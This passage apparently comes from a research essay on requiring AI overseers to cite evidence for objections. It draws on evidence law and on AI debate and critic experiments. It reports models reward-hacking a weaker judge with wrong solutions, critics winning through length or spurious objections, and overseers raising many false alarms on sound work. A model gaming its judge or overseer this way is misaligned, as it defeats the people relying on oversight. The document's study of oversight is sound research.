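Courts mix up these levels. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had treated the reliability requirements for expert testimony as questions of weight, leaving to the jury what the judge should have decided. In response, the rule-makers amended the rule in 2023 to state that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. To decide relevance, the judge applies a lower standard and asks only whether a jury could reasonably find that the evidence bears on the case. A team that checks an overseer's citations has to choose between similar standards. It can require that a cited passage probably supports the claim, or only that a reasonable reader could take it as support, which lets through far more objections.

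### Citing particular parts of the record

The closest American equivalent to a citation rule is Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 56, on summary judgment. A judge grants summary judgment, without a trial, when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter and the law favors one side. A party that says a fact is or is not in dispute can support this by citing "particular parts of materials in the record" (Justia's *Rule 56*), including documents and sworn testimony. According to *FRCP 56 Summary Judgment*, the party can instead show that the opponent's citations do not establish the point, or that the opponent cannot produce admissible evidence for it.

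The judge has to consider only the passages that the parties cite, but may read further. This spares the judge from searching thousands of pages and still lets the judge notice something that both sides overlooked.

Rule 56 is also less strict about missing support than a program that deletes every claim without a source. If a party fails to support a fact properly, the judge may give it another chance. A party that cannot yet present essential facts can explain why in a sworn statement, and the judge may then postpone the ruling and allow time to gather evidence. An overseer reviewing the benefits form could similarly state that it suspects the wording does harm, that the record holds no completion rates for applicants without a fixed address, and that a trial with twenty of them would help settle the question. The objection would cite no evidence of harm, but a reader could confirm that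 the completion rates are missing and decide whether the trial is worth running.

### Hunches and bare say-so

Police need less proof to stop someone than a court needs to convict, but they still need facts. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a store, looking in the window and conferring, about two dozen times in all. He suspected a robbery, stopped and frisked them, and found guns. The Supreme Court upheld the search, but held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with reasonable inferences from them, justify the intrusion, and that a hunch is not enough.

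That test does not require a document. The detective relied on what he had seen, and each walk past the window was innocent on its own. An overseer under a similar rule could list several small facts, none of them a fault, and state what it infers from them together. American courts also generally don't consider whether those facts were the officer's actual reason for acting. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court upheld a stop for a minor traffic offense because the offense was real, even though the vice-squad officers may have used it as a pretext to look for drugs. A similar rule for an AI overseer would test whether the cited evidence supports the objection, but not whether that evidence was the overseer's actual reason for objecting (citation faithfulness).

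A requirement to give facts can become a matter of filling in a form. New York police officers recorded their grounds for street stops largely by ticking boxes, such as "furtive movements". In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge considered data on 4.4 million stops, 88% of which led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Those stops were not necessarily unjustified, since a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be wrong. The judge found terms like "furtive movements" too vague to justify a stop on their own, and ordered the department to have officers describe their reasons in their own words.

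In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the experts did cite sources. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer and blamed it partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals in the equipment he worked on. His experts relied on studies of infant mice that developed cancer after massive doses, and on studies of people exposed at work or elsewhere. The mice had a different type of cancer from Joiner's. One study of workers declined to conclude that PCBs were the cause, and another did not mention PCBs. The Supreme Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, or bare say-so. A program that checks whether quotations are genuine would not flag citations like these.

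Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, thought it was not unscientific for experts to reach a conclusion by weighing all the available studies together. Similarly, a checker who asks whether each citation alone proves an overseer's objection will reject sound objections that rest on several pieces of partial evidence.

An expert may also rely on experience instead of studies. According to an official note that Furman quotes, the expert must then explain how the experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. An overseer with no passage to cite could at least give that kind of explanation.

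### Who loses when the evidence runs out

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle a question. It also determines what an objector must bring, as *Celotex v. Catrett* (1986) shows. Myrtle Catrett sued a group of companies, alleging that asbestos had caused her husband's death. To win against Celotex at trial, she would have had to prove that he had been exposed to its products. Celotex pointed out that she had named no witness who could testify to that exposure, but did not prove that there had been none. The Supreme Court held that pointing to such a gap can be enough when the other side bears the burden of proof.

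The decision applies only if the party with the burden has had adequate time to gather evidence. Justice White added in a concurring opinion that a bare assertion that the plaintiff has no evidence was not enough. When the case went back, the appeals court found enough in Catrett's papers for a trial, including a letter from an official at one of her husband's former employers.

Whether the objection "you have not shown that this is safe" works therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the work is safe, an overseer can object without citing evidence of harm. It only has to identify what the developer was supposed to prove and where the proof is missing. With the benefits form, it could object that nobody without a fixed address has tried the new version, which anyone can check against the list of tests. But if the work goes ahead unless the overseer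 proves a fault, the same objection won't stop it.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative, and US law required it to show that the drug was safe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, held up the application because the company's safety data were inadequate. She had no evidence at the time that the drug caused birth defects. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following year. If Kelsey had needed to cite a source for that harm, the drug would probably have gone on sale.

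However, people remember the case because her caution turned out to be right, and caution also has drawbacks. Congress responded to thalidomide with a stricter drug law. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that patients lost more from the resulting drop in new drugs than they gained from the law. The burden of proof on a developer also has no natural limit, because an overseer can always name another untested group. An organization that puts the burden on the developer therefore has to decide in advance what proof is enough.

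Courts can also divide the burden into stages. Furman sets out a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which the federal evidence committee may hold in reserve until courts need it. A party that calls a video fake would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI had fabricated it. Only then would the other party have to prove that the video is more likely than not authentic. The committee does not want a bare claim of "deepfake" to put everyone to the expense of proving that their recordings are genuine. (The problem is still rare in court. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported having dealt with it.)

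Under a similar rule for AI oversight, a complaint from one homeless shelter might be enough to open an inquiry into the benefits form, and the developer would then have to produce completion rates. Such a rule suits harms that leave a faint trace, especially when the developer holds most of the evidence, but it does not help with harms that have left no trace.

### When a missing entry is evidence

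Celotex used a gap in the record to show that its opponent had not proved something. A party can also use a gap to prove that an event did not happen, and Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7) covers gaps in an organization's records. According to Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the organization must have regularly kept a record of such matters, and the opponent must not have shown that the source of the information or other circumstances make the record untrustworthy. For public records, a separate rule in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2012) requires testimony or a certificate that a "diligent search" found nothing.

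In *United States v. De Georgia* (1969), decided before the rule existed, prosecutors had to show that a Hertz rental car was stolen. A Hertz security manager testified that the company's computer system held no rental agreement for the car after its last return. The appeals court accepted this as evidence that nobody had rented the car since then. The inference works because a rental company has strong reasons to record every rental.

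*Business Records* lists the usual reasons for trusting routine records, including systematic checking, "habits of precision", the organization's reliance on the records and a duty to be accurate. A log that software writes automatically for every command has several of these advantages, but an agent's summary of its own session does not, because the agent chooses what to leave out.

In the benefits form example, the rule's logic allows the overseer to cite the absence of tests in the log as evidence that the agent ran none. The developer can answer that the logging failed or that the tests ran on another machine. By the same logic, the developer can't argue that the wording is harmless because the files contain no complaint about it. Nobody regularly records why people close a web page, so the missing complaint proves very little.

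The federal rule requires the opponent to raise doubts about the record, whereas the North Carolina version that UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records [Rule 803(7)]* reproduces does not assign that task to either side. A developer can raise such doubts when an overseer relies on a gap in the log, because the developer can find out whether the logging worked. But when the developer relies on a gap, the overseer may have no access to the system that kept the record. An organization that copies the rule should therefore make the developer vouch for its logs in both cases.

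Meeting these conditions only lets the jury consider that the entry is missing. How much its absence proves still depends on how reliably such events are recorded, just as the chance of harm after a review that raised no objection depends on it.

### Two eyewitnesses or a confession

Courts in much of continental Europe once fixed in advance how much proof each kind of evidence supplied. *Torture and the Law of Proof* (Langbein, 1977) describes this Roman-canon system, which jurists developed from the thirteenth century. The Church had just withdrawn its priests from trials by ordeal, and judges needed a way to condemn people that did not seem to depend on one man's opinion. Under the new system, a court could convict someone of a capital crime only on the testimony of two eyewitnesses or on a confession. Circumstantial evidence was not enough, even if a man had run from the victim's house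 with a bloody dagger and the stolen goods.

Few murders have two eyewitnesses, so courts needed confessions. A judge could order torture once there was enough evidence against a suspect, such as one eyewitness or strong circumstantial evidence. Jurists knew that people under torture will say whatever makes it stop. They told judges to avoid leading questions and to look for details that only the culprit could know, but judges often ignored these safeguards. In England, where juries could convict on any evidence that persuaded them, torture never became part of ordinary criminal procedure. The two systems differed in many other ways, but the contrast fits Langbein's explanation that courts turned to torture because the standard of proof was so strict.

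Langbein also argues that the standard weakened before torture was abolished. During the seventeenth century, judges increasingly imposed lesser punishments, such as forced labor, when circumstantial evidence persuaded them. Torture had thus lost much of its purpose by the time eighteenth-century rulers abolished it. After the Revolution, France adopted *intime conviction*, or inner conviction, and free evaluation of evidence spread across the continent in the nineteenth century. Damaška (2019), in *Evaluation of Evidence*, argues that the older system was never as mechanical as its critics believed and left judges more room to assess evidence themselves.

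A citation rule is far milder than the Roman-canon system but creates a similar incentive. An overseer that may object only in one approved form has a reason to fake that form when it lacks the evidence, for example by inventing a citation. Judges who evaluate evidence freely can still be required to explain their decisions. Professional judges in continental Europe generally have to give written reasons, which a higher court can review. An overseer could likewise object on any ground as long as it explained how what it saw led to its conclusion.

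### Bentham's case against exclusion

In the early nineteenth century, English courts refused to hear many witnesses, including the parties to a civil case and anyone with a financial interest in the outcome. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, attacked these rules in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He wanted courts to hear all relevant evidence unless it would cause more delay, expense or vexation than it was worth. A witness with a motive to lie may still tell the truth, and a judge who knows the motive can allow for it. Excluding the witness guarantees that the testimony is lost, to avoid a deception that might never happen. It also weakens deterrence, because offenders have little to fear from witnesses whom no court will hear. Parliament removed most of the old bars on witnesses during the century.

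Applicants without a fixed address are in a similar position if a citation rule admits only logs and published studies. They could describe what happened to them, but the overseer could not cite their accounts.

Defenders of exclusion doubt that people can give weak evidence only the weight it deserves. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave judges hypothetical cases and varied whether the materials included information they were supposed to disregard. Several kinds of information swayed the judges anyway, although they managed to ignore others. Marking an objection "no source" may therefore not stop it from influencing the reader. In *The Best Evidence Principle*, Nance (1988) defends exclusion on a different ground, arguing that it pushes parties to bring the best evidence they can get. If the court will not hear a rumor, the lawyer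 has to find a witness who can testify directly. A citation rule could similarly make an overseer check the log instead of guessing, but only if a log exists.

In *Evidence Law Adrift*, Damaška (1997) ties the Anglo-American rules to lay juries, short continuous trials and lawyers who control the evidence. The case for exclusion is weaker where professional judges gather evidence over time and give reasons. Most AI reviews resemble that second setting, since the reader can ask for reasons, request more evidence and return to the question later. The best argument for deleting uncited objections is probably Bentham's own exception for expense and delay, because a team that receives hundreds of them a day cannot investigate each one.

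### What a log has to contain

An overseer sometimes cannot prove its objection even from a complete log. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for whether an AI agent's records are enough to answer a legal question. They are enough if some procedure could work out the correct answer from them. No such procedure exists if two different histories would have left the same record but require different answers.

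In one of Janssen's examples, a company has two AI agents. Agent A may read confidential documents about a deal, and agent B may send messages to the trading desk. The log shows that A read the documents and B sent a message, both with permission. It cannot show whether B's message contained information from the documents, which is the only thing that matters. To show that, the record needs what Janssen calls *typing*, which here means labels that mark the documents as confidential and the trading desk as barred from receiving confidential material. It also needs a *relation*, which here means a link that traces the contents of the message back to the documents.

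In the other examples, a log may show that an agent acted but not whether a person had the authority and enough time to stop it, or that the agent used delegated authority but not whether someone had already revoked it. Making the log tamper-evident does not help, because that only shows that nobody altered the entries. Janssen applies the point to the EU's AI Act, which requires both automatic logging and effective human oversight of high-risk systems. A company could satisfy the logging duty with a record that cannot show whether oversight was possible.

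The criterion is necessary but not sufficient for a record, because someone can still enter false labels. It also covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events, and Janssen explicitly leaves out fairness and non-discrimination. It covers a claim like "The agent skipped the tests", but "The wording makes applicants without a fixed address give up" is a statistical claim about many people, so even a record that meets the criterion might not settle it.

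Janssen's claim that every finding needs both typing and a relation looks too strong, because Janssen's own plan for testing the criterion includes findings that depend on typing alone. One panel of practitioners would see only a log, a second would also see where the information came from, and a third would see all of that plus the legal labels. All three could answer "cannot determine". If the panel with only the log did as well on relational questions as the panel with everything, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. Janssen has not reported any results, so the argument still rests on examples that assume the log lacks the decisive fact. It is therefore more useful as a checklist for designing records than as evidence about how real logs perform.

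### Machine evidence without an expert

A court might also have to decide whether an AI overseer's own report is admissible. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same output from a person would count as expert testimony. The redraft that Furman presents would require the party to show that the output will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. The party would ordinarily need an expert who can explain how the system produced the output, and could use other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

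Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible effective date more than three years away. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the evidence committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Some commentators thought it was too early for any rule, and most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence but decided not to publish the new version yet. U.S. Courts (2026) still listed the rule as under consideration in September. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium the committee scheduled for October on whether the rule was necessary at all.

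The draft's explanatory note is useful to designers of overseers whether or not the rule is adopted. It advises courts to consider what records the system keeps and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party may still show this with an expert's account of the system's training and validation studies that show a low error rate.

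An overseer could earn trust for its uncited objections in the same way, if independent checks had found that nearly all its earlier ones were right. But a track record is weak evidence about any single objection. If the record covered only faults that testers could confirm from logs, it also would not show how well the overseer judges a form's effect on people who never appear in those logs.

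## Debate experiments with quoted passages

Experimenters, unlike courts, can pick questions with known answers. Researchers have used such questions to test debate, often by having two debaters defend different answers and quote from a text. The judge in these experiments corresponds to the reader of a review, and the debaters are closer to an overseer because they look for faults in the other side's case and cite evidence of those faults.

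### A judge who cannot read the story

Many of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The experimenters choose questions that careful readers get right and hurried readers often get wrong, and keep only two answers to each, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. In the usual design, the debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters write or quote. General knowledge is little help because the stories are obscure.

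For comparison, other judges hear from a single adviser who has read the story, a setup that researchers call *consultancy*. The experimenters tell the adviser which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. The judge can question the adviser but can't consult anyone else. An overseer whose review gets no reply is in much the same position as this adviser.

A judge who cannot see the story cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one, so a program checks the quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had debaters put their quotations between tags. The program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise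 Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) highlighted genuine quotations in yellow and limited each debater to 250 quoted characters per turn.

### Extracts helped, but arguments did not

The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for each answer to a question about a story. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three extracts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who could open the story for 90 seconds and click on an extract to see it in the text. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

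One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments with their own extracts, and gave 16 selected judges five minutes for each decision. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw the story and extracts, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant. A scoring system that rewarded judges for abstaining when unsure did not make the arguments useful either.

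These judges could search the story themselves, and a few minutes of skimming may have helped them more than someone else's argument. Still, the first experiment is encouraging for a citation rule, because the quoted passages helped even when the surrounding prose did not.

### Adding an opponent

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, and they recruited better debaters, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single adviser.

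Debates revealed less of the story than single-adviser sessions (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%) and were shorter, so the opponent did not help by exposing more of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a lone adviser has to provide many quotations to be believed. The comparison is imperfect because they added the adviser condition partway through the project and the group of debaters changed over time. The 10-point difference was also barely significant (p = 0.04).

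When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. As an adviser defending the wrong answer, it fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers.

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a second model pick the most persuasive. They allowed a single adviser twice as many words per turn as each debater to keep the total amount of text equal.

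| Study | Debaters or adviser | Judges | Judge alone, without the story | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an adviser who could quote the story raised human judges' accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding an opponent to argue the other side raised it by another 10. For AI judges, the gains were 6 and 22 points. Selecting more persuasive arguments also made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. However, the experimenters made the single adviser defend a wrong answer half the time, so it is an easy method to beat. An overseer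 that chooses its own objections should do better than such an adviser.

Having an opponent may matter more than the opponent's replies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes debates with only one turn, in which neither side can respond to the other, so the judge reads what two separate advisers would have written. Before the models were trained, judges were equally accurate in both formats. After training, judges assessed the arguments of models trained to win debates more accurately than those of models trained as advisers. Judges were about as accurate after one turn as after two. During training, a debater is rewarded little for an argument that looks weak beside its opponent's, and this may improve its arguments even if nobody rebuts them.

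### When nothing is hidden

In all these experiments except the two from 2022, the judge sees the text only through the debaters. Debate could therefore seem effective simply because it gives the judge evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with AI judges on nine tasks. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

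Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks. On the hidden-article tasks, it also beat a judge who answered without help, but it did not match a judge who read the article. On the other tasks, it did little or no better than a judge working alone. So much of the benefit in the QuALITY experiments probably came from access to the text. Most readers of AI reviews are between a judge who can't see the article and one who has read it, since they can open the log or the code but don't have time to read it all.

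Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to what an overseer does. A single adviser then convinced the judge as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the AI had an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting correct ones.

Newer work has found conditions in which debate helps even when nothing is hidden. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. No model had to defend a position it considered false. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The rate at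 which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

The successful critics gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarize the objection instead of testing it. More rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five combinations are too few to show why debate worked in only some of them, but the result is another reason to accept runnable tests as citations.

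Debate can also help people when there is no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Because the debate group started 10 points lower, the 9-point difference at the end is a fairer estimate of what the opponent added than the difference in gains. Each experiment had only about a hundred people, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%.

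A critic can also do harm if its reward depends only on persuading the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Training a critic alongside it kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early trials the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Limiting it to 150 words solved the problem, although a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real fault. According to Kenton and colleagues, critics in a similar experiment by Wells and others also learned to win with spurious objections. Nobody in this work tested a citation rule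 instead of the word limit. Such a rule might have helped, because a long objection that cited no checkable error would not have counted.

### What the quotation check adds

Researchers can estimate the effects of hiding the text and of adding an opponent by comparing conditions. The effect of automatically checking quotations is harder to assess, because the hidden-text experiments used this check both with and without an opponent.

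Khan and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of checking quotations against the source text. They let GPT-4-Turbo use only quotations, only arguments, or both. AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, both in debates and with a single adviser. Arguments mostly helped the side defending the wrong answer. This is good evidence for quotations, but the arguments-only condition removed the quotations along with the check. To measure the effect of the check alone, an experimenter would have to let debaters quote as usual but hide the labels that show the judge which quotations were verified. No published study appears to have done this.

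The check probably matters a lot when the judge cannot see the text. Without it, a debater could invent a passage, and an honest opponent could only deny that it exists, so the judge would have to guess who was lying. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to settings with verifiable evidence. But nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were genuine, so removing the labels might have changed little at first. The labels also gave debaters a reason to quote accurately, because the model that picked the most persuasive argument was shown them. Without the labels, debaters might invent more passages.

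Labels do not always work either, since some AI judges gave weight to unverified quotations despite their instructions. An organization could have the program remove these quotations instead, but it might then lose a real one because of a copying error. The program is less necessary if the reader can click through to the source, as Parrish and colleagues' judges could.

### True quotations that mislead

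In one of Parrish and colleagues' stories, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question asks for the ship's main concern. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer says it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same exchange, in which the ship pleads with a passenger not to get hurt because its masters would be displeased. The writer defending the wrong answer took this as a sign that the masters were bounty hunters, who would want their captives undamaged. An automatic check would have passed the quotation because it was genuine.

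The counter-argument had two points. The first was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, so a judge without the story would have to take it on trust. The second was a quoted line in which the ship says its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. Anyone can compare that line with the bounty-hunter theory and see that the two fit badly.

More often, the problem is what a speaker leaves out. For example, an overseer might quote a log line showing that an agent skipped its tests but omit a later line showing that the agent ran them. The accusation is false even though the citation is accurate. If the agent is allowed to reply, it can quote the later line, and the reader can settle the matter in seconds.

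Omitted evidence was the main cause of error with single advisers. Khan and colleagues reviewed every case where a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the single-adviser sessions that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. Judges often asked for contrary passages, but when none came, they could not tell whether none existed or the adviser was hiding them. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of the sessions their judges got wrong.

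An opponent reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. In debates, the most common problem was the honest side overlooking a good passage or choosing a poor one, which contributed to 67% of the mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates and 46% in Michael and colleagues'. Multiplying these shares by the overall error rates gives a rough comparison. Hidden evidence contributed to a wrong decision in about 16% of Khan and colleagues' single-adviser sessions, and the honest side's poor use of evidence did so in about 8% of their debates. For Michael and colleagues, the figures are about 14% and 7%. The two categories are not identical, but in both studies an opponent seems to have prevented roughly half of the errors that come from missing evidence.

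Rereading the same quotations is a poor substitute for hearing from an opponent. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that AI models often accept unsupported claims when they see only true but selected fragments. Most of the claims were still accepted after a majority vote or a second review of the same fragments. The reader needs a passage from elsewhere in the record. The debaters' instructions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tell each side to look for reference sources that counter the opponent's claims.

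Some correct answers are hard to defend with quotations. Khan and colleagues found this difficulty in 26% of the mistaken debates, and in 14% the correct answer depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. This happened even though the experimenters had kept only questions that careful readers of the story all answered correctly. Reviews of real work aren't filtered this way, so they probably contain more sound objections that no single passage can establish.

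## Experiments that require an AI overseer to cite

In the debate experiments, the experimenters usually told each side which answer to defend, but an overseer chooses its own objections and can object to something that isn't wrong. Researchers at OpenAI had this problem when they trained models to write free-form critiques. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave people model-written critiques of summaries. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them, but still had to work out which critiques were right. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported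 fewer false ones.

CriticGPT attached its comments to quotations from the code, but these citations show only where a supposed fault is. Later experiments asked for evidence that the fault is real. Some only requested citations, while others used a program to discard any verdict that the cited evidence did not match. A request can change how the overseer looks for faults, but discarding can do so only if the overseer knows about it in advance. Otherwise, it only removes verdicts the overseer has already reached.

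### Asking for a citation with each objection

The most direct test of asking an overseer to cite evidence is *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), from the company Hosho. In the experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in 166 answers that AI assistants had written from retrieved passages. Human annotators had marked errors in 133 of the answers and found none in the other 33. Gemini always saw the user's question and a list of what counts as a defect, and the experimenters varied how they presented the source.

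| How the overseer received the source | Recall | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source as plain text | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Numbered sentences, with a citation for each defect | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| A graph linking claims to evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

Numbering the sentences and requiring citations cut false alarms by 14% and lowered recall by half a point. Kumar and colleagues say this gain in precision had the smallest downside of any they measured. The gain was small, though, with about 95 false complaints instead of 111 on 33 error-free answers, in a single run with one model as the overseer. They had predicted a fall of at least 25%. They also introduced the numbering and the citation requirement together, and numbering alone might help an overseer find its way through a source.

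The overseer still made almost three false complaints about each sound answer, partly because the experimenters ran it three times on every answer and kept any complaint that came up at least once. This raises both recall and false alarms, and it probably makes the overseer look worse than one a company would deploy.

If the overseer had only become more cautious, false alarms should have fallen less. The signal detection formulas predict that losing half a point of recall at this level would reduce false alarms by roughly 3% to 6%, for an overseer that wrongly flags between 10% and 50% of sound sentences. The observed reduction was 14%, so citing may also have improved the overseer's judgment, plausibly because an overseer looking for a sentence to cite sometimes finds one that confirms the answer and drops the complaint. With so few error-free answers, the difference could also be due to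 chance.

The small loss of recall is a little surprising because some errors in this dataset are statements that the passages neither confirm nor contradict, so no sentence proves them wrong. If the overseer had withheld all objections to these statements, recall would probably have fallen much further. Perhaps it cited the nearest relevant sentence or reported the error without a proper citation. Either would be a reasonable response to a request for citations, but a program that checked whether each cited sentence proved the error would have rejected those objections.

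### What the overseer has in front of it

Other changes had much larger effects than the citation requirement. Kumar and colleagues gave the overseer every combination of the question, the source and the list of defects, and averaged the effect of adding each. Adding the source raised recall by 32 percentage points. Adding the list removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, over seven times as many as the citation requirement did. Adding the question improved neither measure. A team that wants fewer false alarms should therefore probably write down what counts as a defect before it asks for citations.

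One example shows why an overseer needs to see the source. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the retrieved passages did not settle the question. The reply sounded sensibly cautious, and an overseer that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the overseer also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot, which made the reply false.

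Giving the overseer the source document improved its accuracy more than using a more capable model did. On 1,100 claims from a set of fact-checking benchmarks, three models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more had balanced accuracies of 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it.

Access to the source can also prevent unfounded objections. When the overseer reviewed sentences in news summaries without seeing the article, it found 93% of the errors but also flagged 80% of the correct sentences. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer errors. An overseer without the facts apparently objects to most of what it reads, and much of a record's value is in showing it when an objection isn't warranted.

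Giving the overseer the wrong document did more harm than giving it none. Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with one of similar length from a different question. The overseer raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer with the wrong source, 12.4 with no source, and 7.5 with the right one. Recall was also higher with the wrong source than with none (76% versus 61%), but probably because an overseer that flags more text will hit more errors by accident. A citation rule would not necessarily prevent the extra false alarms, because the overseer could still quote genuine sentences from an irrelevant document.

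Even a correct document can mislead an overseer. When the overseer received a good human-written summary alongside the news article, it wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% without the summary. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, and the overseer seems to have treated any fact missing from the human summary as an error. A reference answer did help on questions with only one right answer. An organization that adds an example of good work to the record should therefore make clear that other acceptable work may look different.

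Kumar and colleagues also tested a program built to cite evidence for every objection. It uses a small model to decide whether each claim follows from the source, and its reports include the sentences and probabilities behind each objection. On answers written from retrieved passages, it found about as many errors as Gemini, with a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, it flagged 96% of the bad ones and 92% of the good ones. The false alarms also came with evidence, so a reader could check the objections more easily than bare assertions, but would have had to reject nearly as many as they accepted.

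### Evidence that the overseer cannot place

An overseer can have the right evidence and still be unable to use it. Chen and colleagues had overseers check restaurant recommendations, and varied whether each customer review named the restaurant it described. The overseers rejected about 52% of the correct recommendations when the reviews lacked names, and about 30% when the names were included. For the most suspicious model, with the most elaborate account of the assistant's checking, the rate fell from 96% to 65%.

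The overseers had to give a reason for each verdict, and the experimenters had two AI models sort the reasons for false alarms into kinds. The two models differed slightly, so the counts below are rounded.

| Reason for rejecting a correct recommendation | Without names | With names |
|---|---|---|
| Could not tell which restaurant a review described | 355 | 0 |
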